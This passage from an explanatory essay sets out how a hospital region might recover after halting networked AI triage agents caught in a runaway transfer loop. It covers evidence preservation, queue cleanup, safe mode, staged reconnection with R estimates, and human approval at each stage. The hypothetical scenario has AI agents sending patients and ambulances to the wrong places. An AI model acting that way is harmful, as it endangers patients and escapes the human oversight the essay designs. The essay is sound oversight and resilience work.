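Before restarting anything else, staff should copy the evidence: logs, queued tasks, the permissions each agent held and the exact version of its model. Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct the incident. After the Iberian blackout, several owners of generating units had no fault records, and pv magazine reports that gaps in the data kept investigators from determining why some units had disconnected. A hospital can't leave its machines untouched for weeks while investigators work, but it can keep copies and restart on other equipment.

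The next task is to find and remove the cause. Gruetzemacher writes that relaxing containment without doing so "resets the clock" to the conditions before the halt. If the hospitals restore the same connections between the same agents, R is 1.2 again, and the next busy afternoon can start the same loop. *A Tutorial on Resilience in Smart Grids* (2023) describes a similar danger in power grids, where connecting a section with an undetected short circuit can destabilise the rest of the grid and make the restart fail.

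The hospitals might remove the cause by changing the agents so that they no longer pass on a patient who has just arrived by transfer. If nobody can find the cause, the hospitals can still resume part of their service by switching to a less disruptive form of containment. Gruetzemacher gives the example of disabling networks before restoring power, so that containment continues. The hospitals could likewise block transfers between agents and then turn triage back on. Gruetzemacher also mentions leaving containment in place indefinitely or replacing the affected infrastructure, but considers this unlikely unless the damage approached an existential scale.

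### Queued work and effects elsewhere

Staff should review the AI's queue before the agents restart. During the four-hour halt, 120 patients arrived at the entrenched department and nurses assessed 60 of them. If the queue still holds all 120 requests and the nurses worked in order of arrival, the first 60 requests are for patients who no longer need an assessment. At 36 an hour, the AI would spend an hour and 40 minutes on them while the other 60 patients waited. Staff should cancel outdated requests, check the rest against what people did by hand, and release them gradually, as grid operators do when they reconnect customers after an outage.

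A halt also leaves in place everything the agents have already done in other systems. Perez lists messages, orders, payments, calendar entries and changed records among the effects that no interruption can undo. Pending instructions may still take effect, because another organisation's computer is carrying them out. An ambulance that has left for the wrong hospital will keep driving after the agent that sent it has stopped. Somebody has to go through the log, contact the recipients and correct each instruction. This work can continue long after the AI is running again.

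Perez proposes delaying the point at which certain actions become irreversible. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a computer system could keep deleted files recoverable. If every routine patient transfer waited ten minutes before taking effect, a breaker that tripped within ten minutes of the loop's start could cancel them all. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous, such as when a patient needs emergency surgery elsewhere. He also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records, out of the agents' reach, and to test whether they can restore them.

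### Safe mode and staged reconnection

In safe mode, a system runs with restricted powers so that people can examine it. Gruetzemacher suggests that AI data centres may need safe modes designed specifically for loss of control. At the hospital, the AI could recommend how urgently to treat each patient, but a nurse would decide, and the AI would be unable to arrange transfers or contact other agents. Staff could compare its recommendations with their own, and the recommendations might save them some time even in safe mode.

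Safe mode can reveal a faulty model or a bad update, but not a loop between hospitals, because the agents are disconnected. Each agent might pass every test alone even if the group had an R of 1.2. The hospitals can find this out only by reconnecting the agents, preferably in small groups that operate like the islands of a power grid.

Measurements at one stage can help predict the next. Suppose each transfer normally reaches six other agents, and staff first restore four of these contacts. As explained earlier, when R is below 1, one action leads on average to 1/(1 − R) actions, including itself. If staff measure an average of 5 actions, R is 0.8, so each contact adds 0.2 and restoring all six would bring R back to 1.2. They should stop at four and look for the cause again. If the average is 2.5, R is 0.6, and six contacts would give 0.9, which is below 1 but leaves little margin. This calculation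 serves the same purpose as simulating a step before energising a line. Staff must be able to trace which transfer led to which, and the prediction assumes that the remaining contacts behave like those already restored.

Restarting a system and restoring its permission to act can also be separate steps. After the blackout, operators suspended Spain's electricity market, and CNMC's *Criterios liquidación 28 y 29 de abril* refers to a specific procedure for suspending and restoring market activities. Similarly, AI agents that buy things could run for a while before being allowed to spend money again.

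### Who approves each stage

Perez found that none of the laws, standards and policies he surveyed specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. Anthropic restored access to its withdrawn models in stages, finishing on 1 July 2026, but no statute required this. The hospitals would have to decide both points themselves before an incident, perhaps as follows.

| Stage | What runs | Evidence needed to begin | Who approves |
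|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records, monitoring and the breaker | Copies of the evidence are secure | Hospital security staff |
| 2 | Triage in safe mode | The breaker trips correctly in a test, and staff have cleared the queue | Senior doctor and technical lead |
| 3 | Triage with normal powers, no transfers | The AI's recommendations are sound | Senior doctor and technical lead |
| 4 | Transfers within small groups of hospitals | Staff have removed the cause | Regional health authority |
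| 5 | Transfers across the region | Measurements predict an R well below 1 | Regional health authority |

Each stage of the restart should be approved by someone who oversees all the hospitals it affects. A single hospital can judge whether its own triage is safe, but it can't see how its transfers affect the other 19. The company that supplies the AI should provide evidence but not have the final say, because it loses money while the system is off. Hospital managers with a full waiting room are also under pressure to restart. Gruetzemacher proposes that restarting a power station after an emergency shutdown should require two people to authenticate themselves physically. Requiring two approvals to move to the next stage would be sensible here too, but any one approver should be able to order a return to the previous stage.

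Approvals take time, and delays are harmful in an entrenched service. If five approvals took an hour each and the nurses got no help from the AI until the end, a four-hour halt would last nine hours and total waiting time would rise about fivefold. The hospitals should name deputies, agree on the evidence in advance and restore triage early, because patients need it most urgently.

They might also decide not to complete the last stage. Gruetzemacher argues that a good recovery restores service quickly and preserves people's ability to change their approach. If the region's doctors find that arranging transfers by telephone takes only slightly longer, they could leave that connection cut.
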